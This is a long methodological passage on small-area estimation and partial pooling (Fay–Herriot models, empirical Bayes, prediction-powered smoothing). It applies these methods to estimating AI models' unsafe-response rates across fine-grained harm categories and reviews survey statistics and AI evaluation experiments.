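The error of a single synthetic estimate is hard to measure when the truth is unknown. One method estimates the squared error by taking the squared gap between the synthetic and direct estimates and subtracting the sampling variance of the direct estimate. If the synthetic estimate for a leaf is 10% and 5 of its 20 responses are unsafe, the estimated typical error is about 11 percentage points. If only 3 are unsafe, the estimated squared error is negative, which a true squared error cannot be. Averaging the estimated squared errors over all leaves gives a stable result, but the average may not describe any particular leaf. Rao and Molina note that methods relying on an average bias fail for areas with strong effects of their own.

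A composite estimate is a weighted average of the direct and synthetic estimates. Some agencies have chosen the weight by a simple rule. The Canadian Labour Force Survey used the direct estimate alone if an area's sample reached two thirds of its expected size. Otherwise it gave the synthetic estimate a weight of about 10%, and never more than 20%. This rule ignores how much areas differ, and it relies on the direct estimate even where the expected sample is tiny. The shrinkage formula instead chooses the weight that minimises the expected squared error.

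A simulation compared these estimators of the number of unemployed people in 14 health districts of the Friuli region in Italy. The researchers drew 400 samples from census data, so they knew the true numbers.

| Estimator | Average relative bias | Average relative error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.8% | 42.1% |
| Synthetic | 9.0% | 23.8% |
| Composite, best weights | 6.0% | 23.6% |
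| Composite, weights from sample size | 2.4% | 31.1% |

The composite estimator with the best weights was barely more accurate than the synthetic one, but it had a third less bias. The researchers computed those weights from the census, which an agency running a real survey could not do.

### The Fay–Herriot model

The most widely used composite estimator came from a programme that shared federal revenue with state and local governments. Fay (2024) recalls in *The Area-Level Model* that Congress directed the US Census Bureau to estimate population and income per head for each of them. The Bureau started from the 1970 census, which had collected incomes from a 20% sample. For places with fewer than 500 residents, it used the surrounding county's income instead of the place's own.

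Robert Fay and Roger Herriot published a better method in 1979. Their model has two equations:

direct estimate = true value + sampling error

true value = prediction from covariates + area effect

The first equation, the sampling equation, describes the noise in the direct estimate. The model treats the variance of that noise, d, as known and lets it differ from place to place. The second, the linking equation, predicts each place's true value from a regression with the same coefficients for every place. The area effect, with variance τ², is the part of the true value that the covariates don't explain. The final estimate uses the shrinkage formula from the previous section, with the regression prediction in place of the parent mean.

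Good covariates reduce τ² because they explain some of the differences between areas. In the Beta(2, 18) example, with 20 prompts per leaf, pooling towards the parent mean gives a typical error of 4.6 points. If covariates explained three quarters of the variance between leaves, the weight on a leaf's own data would fall from 50% to 20%, and the typical error to about 2.9 points.

Fay and Herriot's covariates were the county's income per head and, for most places, house values and the incomes on tax returns. They calculated each place's sampling variance from its population and estimated income, using a formula derived from eight states, rather than estimating it separately for each place. A tester can similarly compute d from a leaf's predicted rate, so that a leaf with no unsafe responses does not get a variance of zero.

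They found that the model's estimates had a smaller average error than either the direct estimates or the county averages. The Bureau adopted the model for places with fewer than 1,000 residents. Fay recalls that limited special census data supported the decision. He also points out that the Bureau was already producing figures for these places, so it had to choose between revising them and leaving them as they were. Publishing figures that an agency had previously withheld as unreliable would have been a different decision. A benchmark that already reports a rate for every leaf faces the same choice as the Bureau, unlike a tester who wants to add new leaves with three prompts each.

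Herriot, one of the model's inventors, also successfully pushed for the 1980 census to sample small places more heavily, which helped reduce the need for the model.

### Area-level and unit-level models

The Fay–Herriot model is an area-level model, which needs only one direct estimate and one sampling variance for each area. A unit-level model uses the individual records. The standard example is by George Battese, Rachel Harter and Wayne Fuller (1988), who estimated the crop acreage of counties with satellite data as a covariate; Ghosh, in *Small Area Estimation*, lists it among the main applications of the field. In a unit-level model,

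outcome for a unit = prediction from the unit's covariates + area effect + unit error

Satellite images cover the whole county, so statisticians know the average covariates for both the county and the sampled land. If the images show a larger share of corn on the sampled land than in the county as a whole, the model can correct for the difference.

The logistic model from the previous section becomes a unit-level model of this kind if it includes features of each prompt, such as its language or jailbreak technique. The equivalent correction for a leaf would need the average features of all requests of that kind, which testers usually have no record of. They can choose a mix, such as half plain and half disguised requests, but the estimate then depends on that choice.

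A unit-level model can use more information and can estimate the noise from all the records. However, it needs the result for every prompt, and its basic form leaves out the weights that correct for unequal chances of selection. An area-level model can work from published rates, and its direct estimates can include the weights. Its weak point is that it needs a sampling variance for each leaf, which is hard to estimate, especially when every result in the leaf is the same.

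Official statisticians have had trouble with such cases too. Because zero has no logarithm, the Census Bureau's log-based county poverty model discarded data from sampled counties where the survey had found no poor children (Slud, 2003). In Kawano and colleagues' tests on benchmark questions, any domain whose sampled answers were all right or all wrong had an estimated variance of zero. They excluded these domains from the comparison, an average of 0.6 out of 34 per sample. Safety data would have many more such domains. With 20 prompts, a leaf with a true unsafe rate of 2% shows no unsafe responses about two-thirds of the time.

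### Poverty estimates and trusted totals

The US Census Bureau's Small Area Income and Poverty Estimates programme is a well-documented use of these methods. It estimates how many people are poor in each state and county, and the federal government uses its figures for school-age children to distribute education funds.

The Census Bureau's *2010–2024 County-Level Estimation Details* describes the current method. A regression predicts the number of poor people in each county from five covariates: the number of people on tax returns with incomes below the poverty line, the number who receive food assistance, the population, the number of people on all tax returns, and the count of poor people in the 2000 census. The Bureau then uses shrinkage weights to combine this prediction with a direct estimate from the large, annual American Community Survey. If the survey sample for a county has no poor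 children, the county gets the regression prediction alone.

The last step is benchmarking, a term that has nothing to do with AI benchmarks. The Bureau multiplies all the county estimates in a state by one factor, so that they add up to a separate estimate for the state:

adjusted estimate = estimate × (trusted total / sum of the estimates)

The National Academies' *Current SAIPE Models*, an expert panel's evaluation of the programme, reports that these adjustment factors averaged 0.97 for 1995, one of the programme's early years, and that two thirds of them were between 0.88 and 1.06. The factors for 1993 and 1995 had little correlation, which suggests that the county model was not consistently too high or too low in particular states.

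In a safety benchmark, the trusted total could be a parent category's observed unsafe rate. Suppose six of its seven leaves each have 2 unsafe responses in 20, and the seventh has 10 in 20. With the Beta(2, 18) distribution, the pooled estimates are 10% for each of the six and 30% for the seventh, which average 12.9%. The parent's observed rate is 15.7%, so benchmarking multiplies every estimate by 1.22. The seventh leaf's estimate rises from 30% to 36.7%, and the others rise from 10% to 12.2%. The average now matches the parent's observed rate, but two thirds of the total increase went to the six leaves whose estimates already matched their observed rates.

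#### How the panel checked the estimates

The panel and the Census Bureau first examined the models' assumptions, for example by checking whether the errors were larger in some kinds of county than in others. The estimated variance between states, after accounting for the covariates, was implausibly zero in every year but 1993. In those years, the direct state estimates had no influence, even where they were quite precise. The panel thought that the Bureau might have overestimated the sampling variances, which would make the variance between states look too small. A tester who treats reworded prompts as independent makes the opposite mistake of underestimating the sampling variance, which makes the leaves appear to differ more than they do.

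They also compared the county model's estimates for 1989 with the 1990 census. The average difference was 11% of the average number of poor school-age children per county, compared with 23% for a simple method that assumed each county's share of the national total had not changed since 1979. The census was an imperfect standard because it measured poverty differently from the survey behind the model and had its own sampling errors. Its sample covered 15 million households, 300 times as many as that survey, but the National Academies pointed out that its estimates were still relatively variable for some small counties.

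The model's errors also followed some patterns that the average did not show. The model overestimated poverty in counties where poverty had fallen most during the 1980s and underestimated it where it had risen most. The panel concluded that no model is likely to predict well for counties that change very much. For counties with many Hispanic residents, the model's estimates were higher than the census figures but lower than the survey data, so the direction of any bias depended on which source was used as the standard.

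Finally, the Bureau asked people with local knowledge to comment on groups of counties whose 1993 estimates looked unusual. They doubted some individual figures but did not identify any type of county where the trend seemed unreasonable. A panel of specialists in particular harms could review leaf estimates in the same way.

### What could replace tax records

The poverty model depends on covariates that are available for every county, are defined in nearly the same way everywhere and come from outside the survey. The programme had no such data for school districts, so it divided each county's estimate among its districts according to their shares in the previous census. In a test on 1989 data, this method had an average error of 22%, twice that of the county model, and it performed poorly for districts with 5,000 or fewer people.

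The closest equivalent for harm categories is probably the unsafe rates of earlier AI models in the same leaves. Kawano and colleagues used similar records for questions with known answers. Whether the model under test answered a question correctly had a correlation of 0.61 with the share of earlier models that did, but only about 0.3 with whether a single earlier model did. Safety benchmarks that have tested many models already have the data to build this covariate, but it may predict less well for safety than for knowledge or reasoning.

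An automated grader is another candidate. An early survey with a similar design is the 1945 Radio Listening Survey, which Rao and Molina describe. It mailed questionnaires to 1,000 families in each of 500 US counties and got a response rate of only 20%. Interviewers then visited a random sample of 85 counties to collect better data. The two measures of the median number of stations heard had a correlation of 0.70, so statisticians fitted a regression to the 85 counties and used it to correct the mail results in the rest:

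predicted number of stations = 0.52 + 0.74 × number in the mail survey

A safety team could have a language model grade every response and have people grade the responses in a random sample of leaves. A grader that is weak on single responses can still be a good covariate for averages. In Kawano and colleagues' study of conversations, an AI judge's scores correlated at only 0.40 with individual users' ratings but at 0.93 with the domains' average ratings.

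Covariates for harm categories have problems that tax records mostly don't have. Earlier AI models answered the same prompts, so a badly worded prompt can affect both the covariate and the new result. Developers also train AI models to fix known failures, which changes the relationship between old and new rates. A leaf where a new AI model does much worse than earlier ones is like a county where poverty has risen sharply, because the covariates will predict too low a rate for it.

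Incomplete covariates can still help. Fay later worked on state estimates of crime from a national survey of victims, using police statistics as the covariate. Police statistics leave out unreported crimes, but the survey can still show how the police figures relate to the total.

### Categories with authors

A county's borders are set before a survey and do not depend on the survey's results. Boundaries sometimes change, and the Census Bureau asks state officials every two years to update those of school districts, some of which cross county lines. But each person still lives in one place, and official records determine which one.

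The people who design a taxonomy decide where each harm category begins and ends, and another team could reasonably divide the same prompts differently. A request for a forged prescription could belong under fraud or under drugs. This choice affects the pooled estimate. Suppose a leaf category of such requests has 5 unsafe responses in 20 and a shrinkage weight of one half. Its estimate is 17.5% if its parent's mean is 10% and 22.5% if its parent's mean is 20%, even though the AI model's responses are the same in both cases.

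Harm categories also lack an equivalent of population. A state's poverty rate is the average of its counties' rates, weighted by the number of people in each. A parent category's unsafe rate usually weights its leaves by the number of prompts, which the test designers chose. Adding 50 prompts to a leaf with a below-average unsafe rate lowers the parent's rate even though the AI model has not changed. Testers who benchmark leaf estimates to the parent's rate are therefore adjusting them to match a number that depends partly on how many prompts the designers gave each leaf.

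### Prompts that nobody sampled at random

The most serious difference is in how the sample is drawn. A good survey uses a probability sample, in which each person in a defined population has a known chance of selection. Safety researchers usually write prompts by hand, collect them from earlier benchmarks or generate them with a language model.

One solution is to treat the benchmark as the whole population, as Kawano and colleagues do. This is useful when testers can run only some of the prompts. They can draw those at random and estimate the AI model's rate of unsafe responses on the full set. But testers who run every prompt once already know the share of unsafe responses in that set. They usually still want to know how the AI model would behave on other requests of the same kind, and a random draw from the benchmark does not show that.

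Kawano and colleagues showed how a biased sample can distort estimates. They used PRISM, a data set in which 1,500 people rated 68,371 responses from 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100, and divided the responses into 63 domains by language model and type of conversation. After rating the responses to a prompt, users chose one and continued the conversation. The chosen responses had an average rating of 81.7, and the others 54.1.

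The team then drew samples in which a chosen response was 0.54 times as likely to appear as a rejected one, and calculated averages as if the samples were random. They repeated this 100 times. The correlation between a response's rating and its inclusion in the sample was only about 0.03 when they sampled 5% of the responses, and the resulting bias was similar to that of a typical online survey of volunteers. As the sample grew, the bias persisted and the share of 95% intervals that contained the true value fell well below 95%.

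A larger sample does not help, as a rough calculation shows. Users usually chose one response out of two, three or four, so this selection would lower the average by roughly 3 to 4 points, whatever the sample size. In separate tests with random samples, the typical error of a domain's direct estimate was 2.5 points when the team sampled 10% of the responses and 1.7 points when they sampled 20%. With a bias of 3 points, 95% intervals based on those errors would contain the true value about 78% of the time with the 10% sample and 57% with the 20% sample.

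Pooling cannot remove this bias. If selection lowers every domain's direct estimate by b points, it also lowers the parent mean by b points. The pooled estimate is then

w × (direct estimate − b) + (1 − w) × (parent mean − b)

which is b points too low for any weight w. Pooling also narrows the intervals, so they miss the true value more often. If the bias differs between domains, the multilevel model treats those differences as real. Covariates do not solve the problem either, because the regression learns from the same biased sample. Kawano and colleagues make the same point about prediction-powered inference, a method that starts from predicted scores for every response and corrects them with the errors found in the labelled sample. Those errors are also unrepresentative. The AI judge in this study could not have compensated, because its scores differed by only about 5 points between chosen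 and rejected responses, compared with about 28 points for the users' ratings.

Safety benchmarks can be biased in either direction. SALAD-Bench chose its attack questions partly because they drew unsafe responses, which raises the measured unsafe rate. A benchmark with only plain requests probably makes AI models look safer than they are, since most of the models tested on DiagSafe failed far more often when the request was disguised. Pooling results across leaves makes the estimates steadier but doesn't remove these biases.

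If testers know the selection probabilities, they can correct the bias with weights. In the PRISM experiment, counting each chosen response 1.85 times (1 divided by 0.54) would correct it. Nobody can calculate such a weight for a prompt that a researcher thought of. Companies that run AI systems can do better by drawing random samples from real conversations, although these samples will contain few examples of rare harms. To find more, they can sample conversations flagged by a filter at a higher rate, as long as they record the rate, give those conversations less weight and also sample some that the filter did not flag.

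## Does pooling make fine-grained AI evaluations more accurate?

Testing whether pooled estimates are more accurate than direct ones requires knowing the true rates. Researchers usually start with a large data set that has a result for every item and treat each group's average over the full data set as its true rate. They then draw a small random sample, compute direct and pooled estimates from it, and measure how far each is from the true rate. They repeat this with new samples to find the typical error. Because the samples are random, these experiments leave out the selection bias that hand-written prompts can introduce, so the estimates may be more accurate than they would be in a real safety test.

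Three teams have run experiments of this kind on AI systems. Kawano and colleagues sampled both benchmark questions with known answers and users' ratings of conversations. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) tested four small language models on question-answering data sets. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) evaluated a system that selects hospital patients for extra care, with separate estimates for groups defined by race, age and gender.

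None of these experiments estimated unsafe rates for harm categories. The closest was by Fogliato and colleagues, who included ToxiGen, a data set for detecting hate speech. They scored AI models on whether their answers were correct, which measures how well a model recognises hate speech but gives little information about how often it would write it.

| Experiment | Groups | Sample size | Source of the true rates | Repetitions |
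|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kawano and colleagues, benchmark questions | 34 task types in 5 benchmarks | about 27 per group | 146 to 670 questions per group | 100 |
| Kawano and colleagues, conversation ratings | 63 combinations of language model and conversation type | about 108 per group | 423 to 1,809 ratings per group | 100 |
| Fogliato and colleagues | 40 to more than 200 per data set | at least 10 in most groups | the full data set | 1,000 |
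| Herlihy and colleagues | 32 combinations of race, age and gender | fewer than 25 in nearly half the groups | 73,988 hospital admissions | 20 |

### Pooling towards a common average

The simplest form of partial pooling uses only the groups' own results and perhaps a taxonomy. Kawano and colleagues tested it on Microsoft's language model phi-4, using 9,324 questions from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmark results. They sampled 10% of the questions in each of 34 task types. The direct estimates of phi-4's accuracy had a typical error (the square root of the average squared error over the task types) of 8.2 percentage points. Pulling all the estimates towards one common average reduced this to 8.0 points. Adding the five benchmarks as parent categories reduced it to 7.8 points, so a plain multilevel model removed only about 5% of the error.

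The shrinkage formula gives a likely reason. With the best weight w on the direct estimate, pooling multiplies the typical error by √w, so it helps little when groups differ by much more than the noise in their direct estimates. For example, if phi-4's true accuracies had a standard deviation of 25 points across task types, a direct estimate with an error of 8.2 points would get a weight of about 90%, and pooling could remove only 5% of the error.

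Fogliato and colleagues found a larger gain. Their empirical Bayes estimator combines each direct estimate with a prediction from a regression on numerical summaries of the questions' text, the AI models' own confidence scores, and indicators for each AI model and task. Across the multiple-choice data sets, the estimator's average squared error was about 30% lower than that of the direct estimates and 20% lower than that of the regression alone. A 30% reduction in squared error reduces the typical error by about 16%.

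The regression seems to have learned little about individual topics. When the team removed groups of features one at a time, the error rose most without the AI model indicators and the confidence scores, while the text summaries and task features seemed to matter little. The predictions were nearly the same for all of an AI model's topics, so the method mostly pulled each topic towards that AI model's general level of accuracy. This is close to the plain pooling that barely helped with phi-4. Pooling may have helped more in Fogliato and colleagues' data because many of their groups had 15 questions or fewer, and pooling helps more when direct estimates are noisier.

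The team also ran a version in which every group had the same number of questions. The table gives the median result across the data sets.

| Questions per group | Squared error of regression alone, relative to direct | Squared error of empirical Bayes, relative to direct | Questions a direct estimate would need to match empirical Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 | about 12 |
| 20 | 1.03 | 0.84 | about 24 |
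| 50 | 1.52 | 0.86 | about 58 |

The last column uses the fact that the variance of a direct estimate is proportional to 1/n. Pooling improved accuracy about as much as adding 2 questions to a group of 10 or 8 questions to a group of 50. The regression alone, which ignores the group's own result, was more accurate than the direct estimates only in the smallest groups.

#### Which pooling method?

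Herlihy and colleagues compared several ways of pooling on the same data. They trained a simple AI system to predict which diabetes patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and assumed the hospital would refer the 20% with the highest scores to a care programme. They then drew repeated samples of 5,000 admissions and estimated six measures of the system's performance in each of the 32 groups, including the false negative rate, the share of returning patients whom the system had not referred. Only 6 patients in a sample of 5,000 were Hispanic women over 80.

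Their own method, structured regression, predicts each group's result from its race, age and gender, from clinical averages such as the number of earlier hospital visits, and from an indicator for the group itself. The fit minimises

sum over groups of (prediction − direct estimate)² / sampling variance + λ × (sum of the absolute values of the coefficients)

The penalty λ controls how much information the groups share. With λ = 0, there is no pooling, because the group indicators let the regression reproduce every direct estimate. A very large λ pools the groups completely by forcing all the coefficients to zero, which gives every group the same value. The team chose λ by cross-validation, which fits the regression on part of the data and checks it on the rest.

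Race, age and gender are crossed, so the estimate for older Hispanic women also draws on data from other older patients, other Hispanic patients and other women. Some harm categories could be crossed too, for example by grouping prompts by both the subject of the request and the technique used to disguise it.

The team compared structured regression with the James–Stein estimator and with an empirical Bayes estimator that has no covariates. Their version of James–Stein shrinks every group by the same weight, while empirical Bayes uses a weight that depends on the group's size. All three performed similarly and were substantially more accurate than the direct estimates, especially in groups of 25 patients or fewer. Structured regression tended to be best in the small groups, and empirical Bayes was marginally better in the large ones. The clinical covariates therefore added little beyond simple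 shrinkage.

Model-based metrics, a more complicated Bayesian method from earlier work, did much worse than these three. The method models the AI system's scores and derives every performance measure from that model. If the assumed distribution of scores is wrong, the error carries over to each estimate.

### Adding predictions from earlier AI models

The largest gains in the phi-4 experiment came from other information about the questions. About 4,400 AI models had answered the same questions, and Kawano and colleagues used the older half to make predictions for phi-4, which was in the newer half. The three sources of predictions they tested were the share of older models that answered a question correctly (historical difficulty), the answers of a small general-purpose older model, and the answers of an older model specialised in mathematics.

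#### Prediction-powered smoothing

Their method, prediction-powered smoothing, starts from prediction-powered inference. This method assumes that testers have a prediction for every question in a task type but have run the new AI model on only some of them:

estimate = average prediction for all questions + average of (result − prediction) for the sampled questions

Suppose a task type has 250 questions, and older AI models answered 60% of them correctly on average. A tester samples 25 questions. Older models answered 66% of these correctly, so the sample is easier than the full set. The new AI model gets 18 of the 25 right, or 72%. Its estimated accuracy on all 250 questions is 60% + (72% − 66%) = 66%, which corrects for the easier sample.

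Such a correction can also add noise. Subtracting the prediction from the result lowers the variance only if a regression of results on predictions has a slope greater than one half. When the predictions were the answers of a single older AI model, the slope was about a third, and prediction-powered inference had a typical error of about 10.5 points, compared with 8.2 for the direct estimate. A tuned version multiplies the correction by the estimated slope, so a poor prediction has little effect. In the example above, a slope of one third would give 72% + ⅓ × (60% − 66%) = 70%. Kawano and colleagues credit Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) with applying this version to evaluations that report results by category. They list Li and Ignatiadis (2025) among the earlier proposals for combining such estimates with shrinkage.

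Prediction-powered smoothing then puts the tuned estimate into the Fay–Herriot model, the regression-based form of shrinkage from survey statistics:

smoothed estimate = w × tuned estimate + (1 − w) × value predicted from the task type's average prediction

The predictions therefore make each task type's own estimate less noisy, and the multilevel model also uses their average as a covariate to set the value towards which it pulls that estimate. The taxonomy version, prediction-powered taxonomy smoothing, adds an effect for each of the five benchmarks to capture variation that task types in the same benchmark share and the covariate doesn't explain.

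#### Where the gain came from

Kawano and colleagues added these parts one at a time. The table gives the typical error with a 10% sample, in percentage points, after each step.

| Method | Historical difficulty | General-purpose model's answers | Maths specialist's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| + pooling towards one common average | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| + correction of each task type's own estimate | 7.2 | 8.0 | 7.8 |
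| + average prediction as a covariate | 6.1 | 7.1 | 7.5 |
| + taxonomy | 5.9 | 7.0 | 7.2 |

When the model included historical difficulty as a covariate, the error fell from 8.2 to 5.9 points (27%). About half of this reduction came from the covariate and more than a third from correcting each task type's own estimate. The taxonomy contributed about 5% and pooling towards a common average about 7%. These shares depend partly on the order in which Kawano and colleagues added the steps. Adding the taxonomy before any predictions reduced the error by 0.23 points, compared with 0.12 when they added it last.

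The general-purpose model was a much better covariate than the maths specialist, although the two models' predictions were about equally good at predicting phi-4's answers to individual questions, with correlations of 0.33 and 0.31. The specialist did well on mathematics and badly on instruction-following, so its averages were a misleading guide to which task types phi-4 would find hard. The taxonomy corrected some of this by giving each benchmark its own effect, and it helped most with the specialist's predictions. An earlier AI model that its developer had trained heavily against one area of harm could mislead in the same way.

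Most safety testers run every prompt in a benchmark, so the average prediction is the same for the sample and the full set, and the correction is zero. The results closest to their situation come from the versions that Kawano and colleagues fitted without the correction. With the taxonomy and historical difficulty as a covariate, the error was 6.5 points, 20% below the direct estimate's error. The error was 7.1 points with the general-purpose model's answers and 7.4 with the specialist's.

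Historical difficulty is an imperfect covariate because a new AI model's strengths and weaknesses may differ from those of its predecessors. Kawano and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang, Dorner and Hardt of methods that predict a full benchmark score from a few chosen questions. When the new AI model was more accurate than those used to build the predictor, none of the methods consistently beat the average score on a random sample of questions. Partial pooling is less affected by this problem because it gives some weight to the new AI model's own results.

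### Is pooling better than more testing?

In the phi-4 experiment, doubling the sample reduced error more than the best pooling method did. Direct estimates from 20% of the questions had a typical error of 5.6 points, compared with 5.9 for taxonomy smoothing with 10%. Given how error depends on sample size, direct estimates would have needed about 17% of the benchmark, or roughly 1,600 questions instead of 932, to match the pooled ones. Combining the two approaches reduced the error further, to 4.4 points for taxonomy smoothing with a 20% sample.

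Pooling reduced error more in the second experiment, on PRISM, the data set of users' ratings from 1 to 100. Direct estimates of average satisfaction from a 10% sample had a typical error of 2.5 points. Prediction-powered smoothing with the best set of covariates reduced this to 1.5 points. Direct estimates from twice as many ratings had an error of 1.7 points, and would have needed ratings for about 23% of the responses to match smoothing.

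For one of these covariates, an AI judge read each conversation and predicted the user's rating, which cost about six dollars for all 68,371 responses. The others were the length of the response, whether it answered the user's opening prompt, and whether the user had preferred it to the alternatives. With the judge's predictions as the only covariate, smoothing reduced the error only to 2.3 points, or to 1.9 when it also used the taxonomy. The user's preference is close to a rating, and it may explain a good part of the additional gain from the other covariates. A safety benchmark rarely has a free signal so closely related to the outcome.

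The value of pooling also depends on the price of extra data. Human ratings and long tests of AI agents can be expensive, while running a short prompt and grading the response with a language model usually costs very little. Kawano and colleagues cite a cost of $9,337 for evaluating one language model on HELM, a large suite of benchmarks. For a benchmark of short harmful requests, writing good new prompts is often the expensive part. Pooling saves most where a leaf has few prompts and suitable new ones are hard to write.

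### Experiments in which pooling did not help

Pooling sometimes made estimates less accurate. Fogliato and colleagues also tested tasks in which the AI models write an answer instead of choosing one. On the text-generation tasks in BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks, the average squared error (multiplied by 1,000) was 1.0 for direct estimates and 1.6 for empirical Bayes, which correspond to typical errors of about 3.2 and 4.0 points. Empirical Bayes reduced the squared error on two other text-generation data sets, from 246.0 to 109.5 on SQuAD2.0 and from 12.2 to 9.6 on TriviaQA.

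Most of the BIG-bench groups were large, so the direct estimates were already precise. The regression predictions were very poor, with a squared error of 19.5. With these averages, the shrinkage formula would give the direct estimate a weight of about 95% and predict a very small improvement. The loss must therefore come from something this simple calculation leaves out, such as errors in the estimated variances or a few groups very far from their predictions.

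The number of groups may also matter. Fogliato and colleagues ran eight prediction tasks on tabular data, such as census and student records. Empirical Bayes was at least as accurate as both the direct estimates and the regression in six of them. In the other two, it beat the direct estimates but was less accurate than the regression alone. Both of these data sets had fewer than 10 groups, which the team suggested may be too few to fit the regression and estimate the variance between groups well. Many parent categories in a harm taxonomy also have fewer than 10 leaves.

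In the PRISM experiment, adding the taxonomy reduced the error from 2.3 to 1.9 points when the AI judge was the only source of predictions, but raised it from 1.5 to 1.7 when the other covariates were included. One possible reason for the increase is that the taxonomy version used a prior that makes variances near zero unlikely, which limits pooling even when the covariates already explain almost all the differences between groups. Because the best version depended on the covariates, Kawano and colleagues recommend comparing the candidates on the sample itself, and they developed a cross-validation score to do this.

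All of these results are averages over many groups. Fogliato and colleagues warn that testers who care about only some groups should not choose a method for its low average error. This warning applies to a safety team that mainly wants to find its worst leaves.

### Are the intervals reliable?

Testers also need to know how uncertain an estimate is. The usual check is coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true rate, which should be close to 95% for 95% intervals. Very wide intervals would pass this check easily, so researchers also compare widths.

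In the phi-4 experiment, all the main estimators had coverage between 93% and 95%. Kawano and colleagues also computed an interval score, which is the width of each 95% interval plus, if the interval misses the true value, 40 times the distance by which it misses. The average score was 0.418 for the direct estimates and 0.295 for taxonomy smoothing with historical difficulty, a reduction of 29%. In the PRISM experiment, coverage was between 94% and 96%, and smoothing narrowed the intervals most where data were scarce. In one sample, in the quarter of domains with the least precise direct estimates, the average interval was 15 points wide for the direct estimates and 7 points wide for the best smoothed estimates. These domains also had the lowest satisfaction, so precision improved most where the service was performing worst.

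Fogliato and colleagues' empirical Bayes intervals were on average 20% narrower than the direct ones, and most had coverage of 90% or more. Their method was designed to stay valid even if the true rates are not normally distributed. Herlihy and colleagues' structured regression kept its coverage close to the intended level with intervals up to 20% narrower. Model-based metrics had the narrowest intervals, but their coverage was well below the intended level. Herlihy and colleagues gave no intervals for James–Stein or their own empirical Bayes estimator because they knew of no standard way to compute them.

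The coverage of a pooled interval is usually an average over groups, as Fogliato and colleagues point out. A direct 95% interval should contain each group's true rate about 95% of the time, but a pooled method can reach the same average with intervals that work very well for most groups and badly for a few. With 34 task types, an average of 94% could mean that 33 have 97% coverage and the interval for the other almost always misses. Testers therefore cannot use the average to judge how reliable the interval is for an unusual group.

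Pooling may narrow intervals but still leave them too wide to show whether groups differ. Herlihy and colleagues tested whether the false negative rate differed between groups and found no statistically detectable variation. Even after pooling, the confidence intervals for most groups were wide and overlapping. The researchers concluded that the samples were too small to tell whether the rates differed, and warned against treating the result as evidence that the system worked equally well for everyone. The same caution applies if a safety test finds no detectable difference between sibling leaves.

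### Results without a known true rate

Other studies compare statistical methods on AI evaluations without knowing the true rates. The main example is HiBayES, multilevel software from the UK AI Security Institute. Luettgau and colleagues say in their summary that the software allows reliable evaluation with smaller data sets and could reduce the cost of testing. Their question-answering examples provide little evidence of this, because every group had hundreds or thousands of items.

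In the data from Luettgau and colleagues, ordinary 95% intervals are nearly identical to those from their multilevel model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered about 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly, and both intervals run from 83% to 85%. For the 1,257 coding tasks, the ordinary interval is 44% to 50% and the multilevel interval is 44% to 49%. With this much data, the shrinkage weight is close to 1 and pooling should make little difference. Luettgau and colleagues concluded that conventional methods are overconfident because the standard errors of the direct estimates were much narrower than the multilevel model's 95% intervals. But a standard error is only about half the distance from the estimate to the edge of a 95% interval, so it always looks narrower.

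They also said that the plain average over all items overestimates Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall performance. Whether it does depends on how overall performance is defined, because the plain average is a good estimate of accuracy on a set with this mix of questions.

Pooling is more likely to help with agent tests, which are often much smaller. Luettgau and colleagues ran four language models on the 165 agent tasks of GAIA, with about 10 attempts at each task, and varied how much reasoning two of the models did before answering. A later paper on the same software, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026), compared four ways of measuring uncertainty on question-answering benchmarks and an agent benchmark. Two ignore the grouping of the data. The other two, the multilevel model and the cluster bootstrap, account for it. The cluster bootstrap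 does this by redrawing whole clusters of results at random many times and recomputing the estimate each time.

On the agent benchmark, the cluster bootstrap's estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. The multilevel estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to it. This stability is useful to a team with a small budget because it suggests that an early estimate will not change much as more results come in. However, it is weaker evidence of accuracy than a comparison with a known true value, because a strong prior can also make estimates stable even when they are wrong.

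### What the results imply for unsafe rates

Rates of unsafe responses differ from accuracy rates in ways that affect how much pooling helps, and the most important is probably how much the leaves vary. The table applies the shrinkage formula to leaves with 20 prompts each and a mean unsafe rate of 10%. Pooling would help somewhat less in a real test, because the formula treats the mean and the between-leaf variance as known, while a tester would have to estimate them.

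| Standard deviation of the leaves' true rates | Weight on a leaf's own data | Typical error of direct estimates | Typical error of pooled estimates | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 8% | 6.7 points | 1.9 points | 71% |
| 6.5 points | 50% | 6.5 points | 4.6 points | 29% |
| 13 points | 82% | 6.0 points | 5.5 points | 9% |
| 20 points | 94% | 5.0 points | 4.9 points | 3% |

The phi-4 result without covariates is similar to the bottom two rows. Some harm categories may be too, such as automated decision-making in AIR-Bench 2024, where Claude 3 Sonnet's refusal rates differed widely between leaves. An AI model that refuses nearly everything would be closer to the top row, where pooling helps most. But in that row a leaf's own data get a weight of only 8%, so the estimate for a single leaf with a high unsafe rate would be pulled almost all the way to its siblings' average.

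Unsafe rates are also often close to zero, and the experiments provide little evidence about that case. Kawano and colleagues left out one task type because phi-4 had answered every question in it correctly. They suggest that smoothing may be more useful for monitoring rare outcomes, where direct estimates can be even less precise, but they did not test this.

Safety researchers could run the same kind of experiment on existing data. For example, the base set of SALAD-Bench has at least 200 questions in every category. A team could run an AI model on all of them, treat each category's unsafe rate on the full set as the truth, and then repeatedly draw 20 questions per category. Comparing the errors of the direct and pooled estimates from these samples, category by category, would show the average gain from pooling and which categories' estimates it made worse.

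## Do harm categories and safety data fit the model's assumptions?

Pooling improves a leaf's estimate only if its siblings' results carry information about it. A multilevel model assumes they do when it treats siblings as exchangeable. It also usually assumes that each prompt is an independent test and that the grader's verdicts are correct. Safety benchmarks often violate these assumptions too.

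### What exchangeability means

Sibling leaves are exchangeable if shuffling their category names would not change a tester's expectations about their unsafe rates. The rates themselves don't have to be equal.

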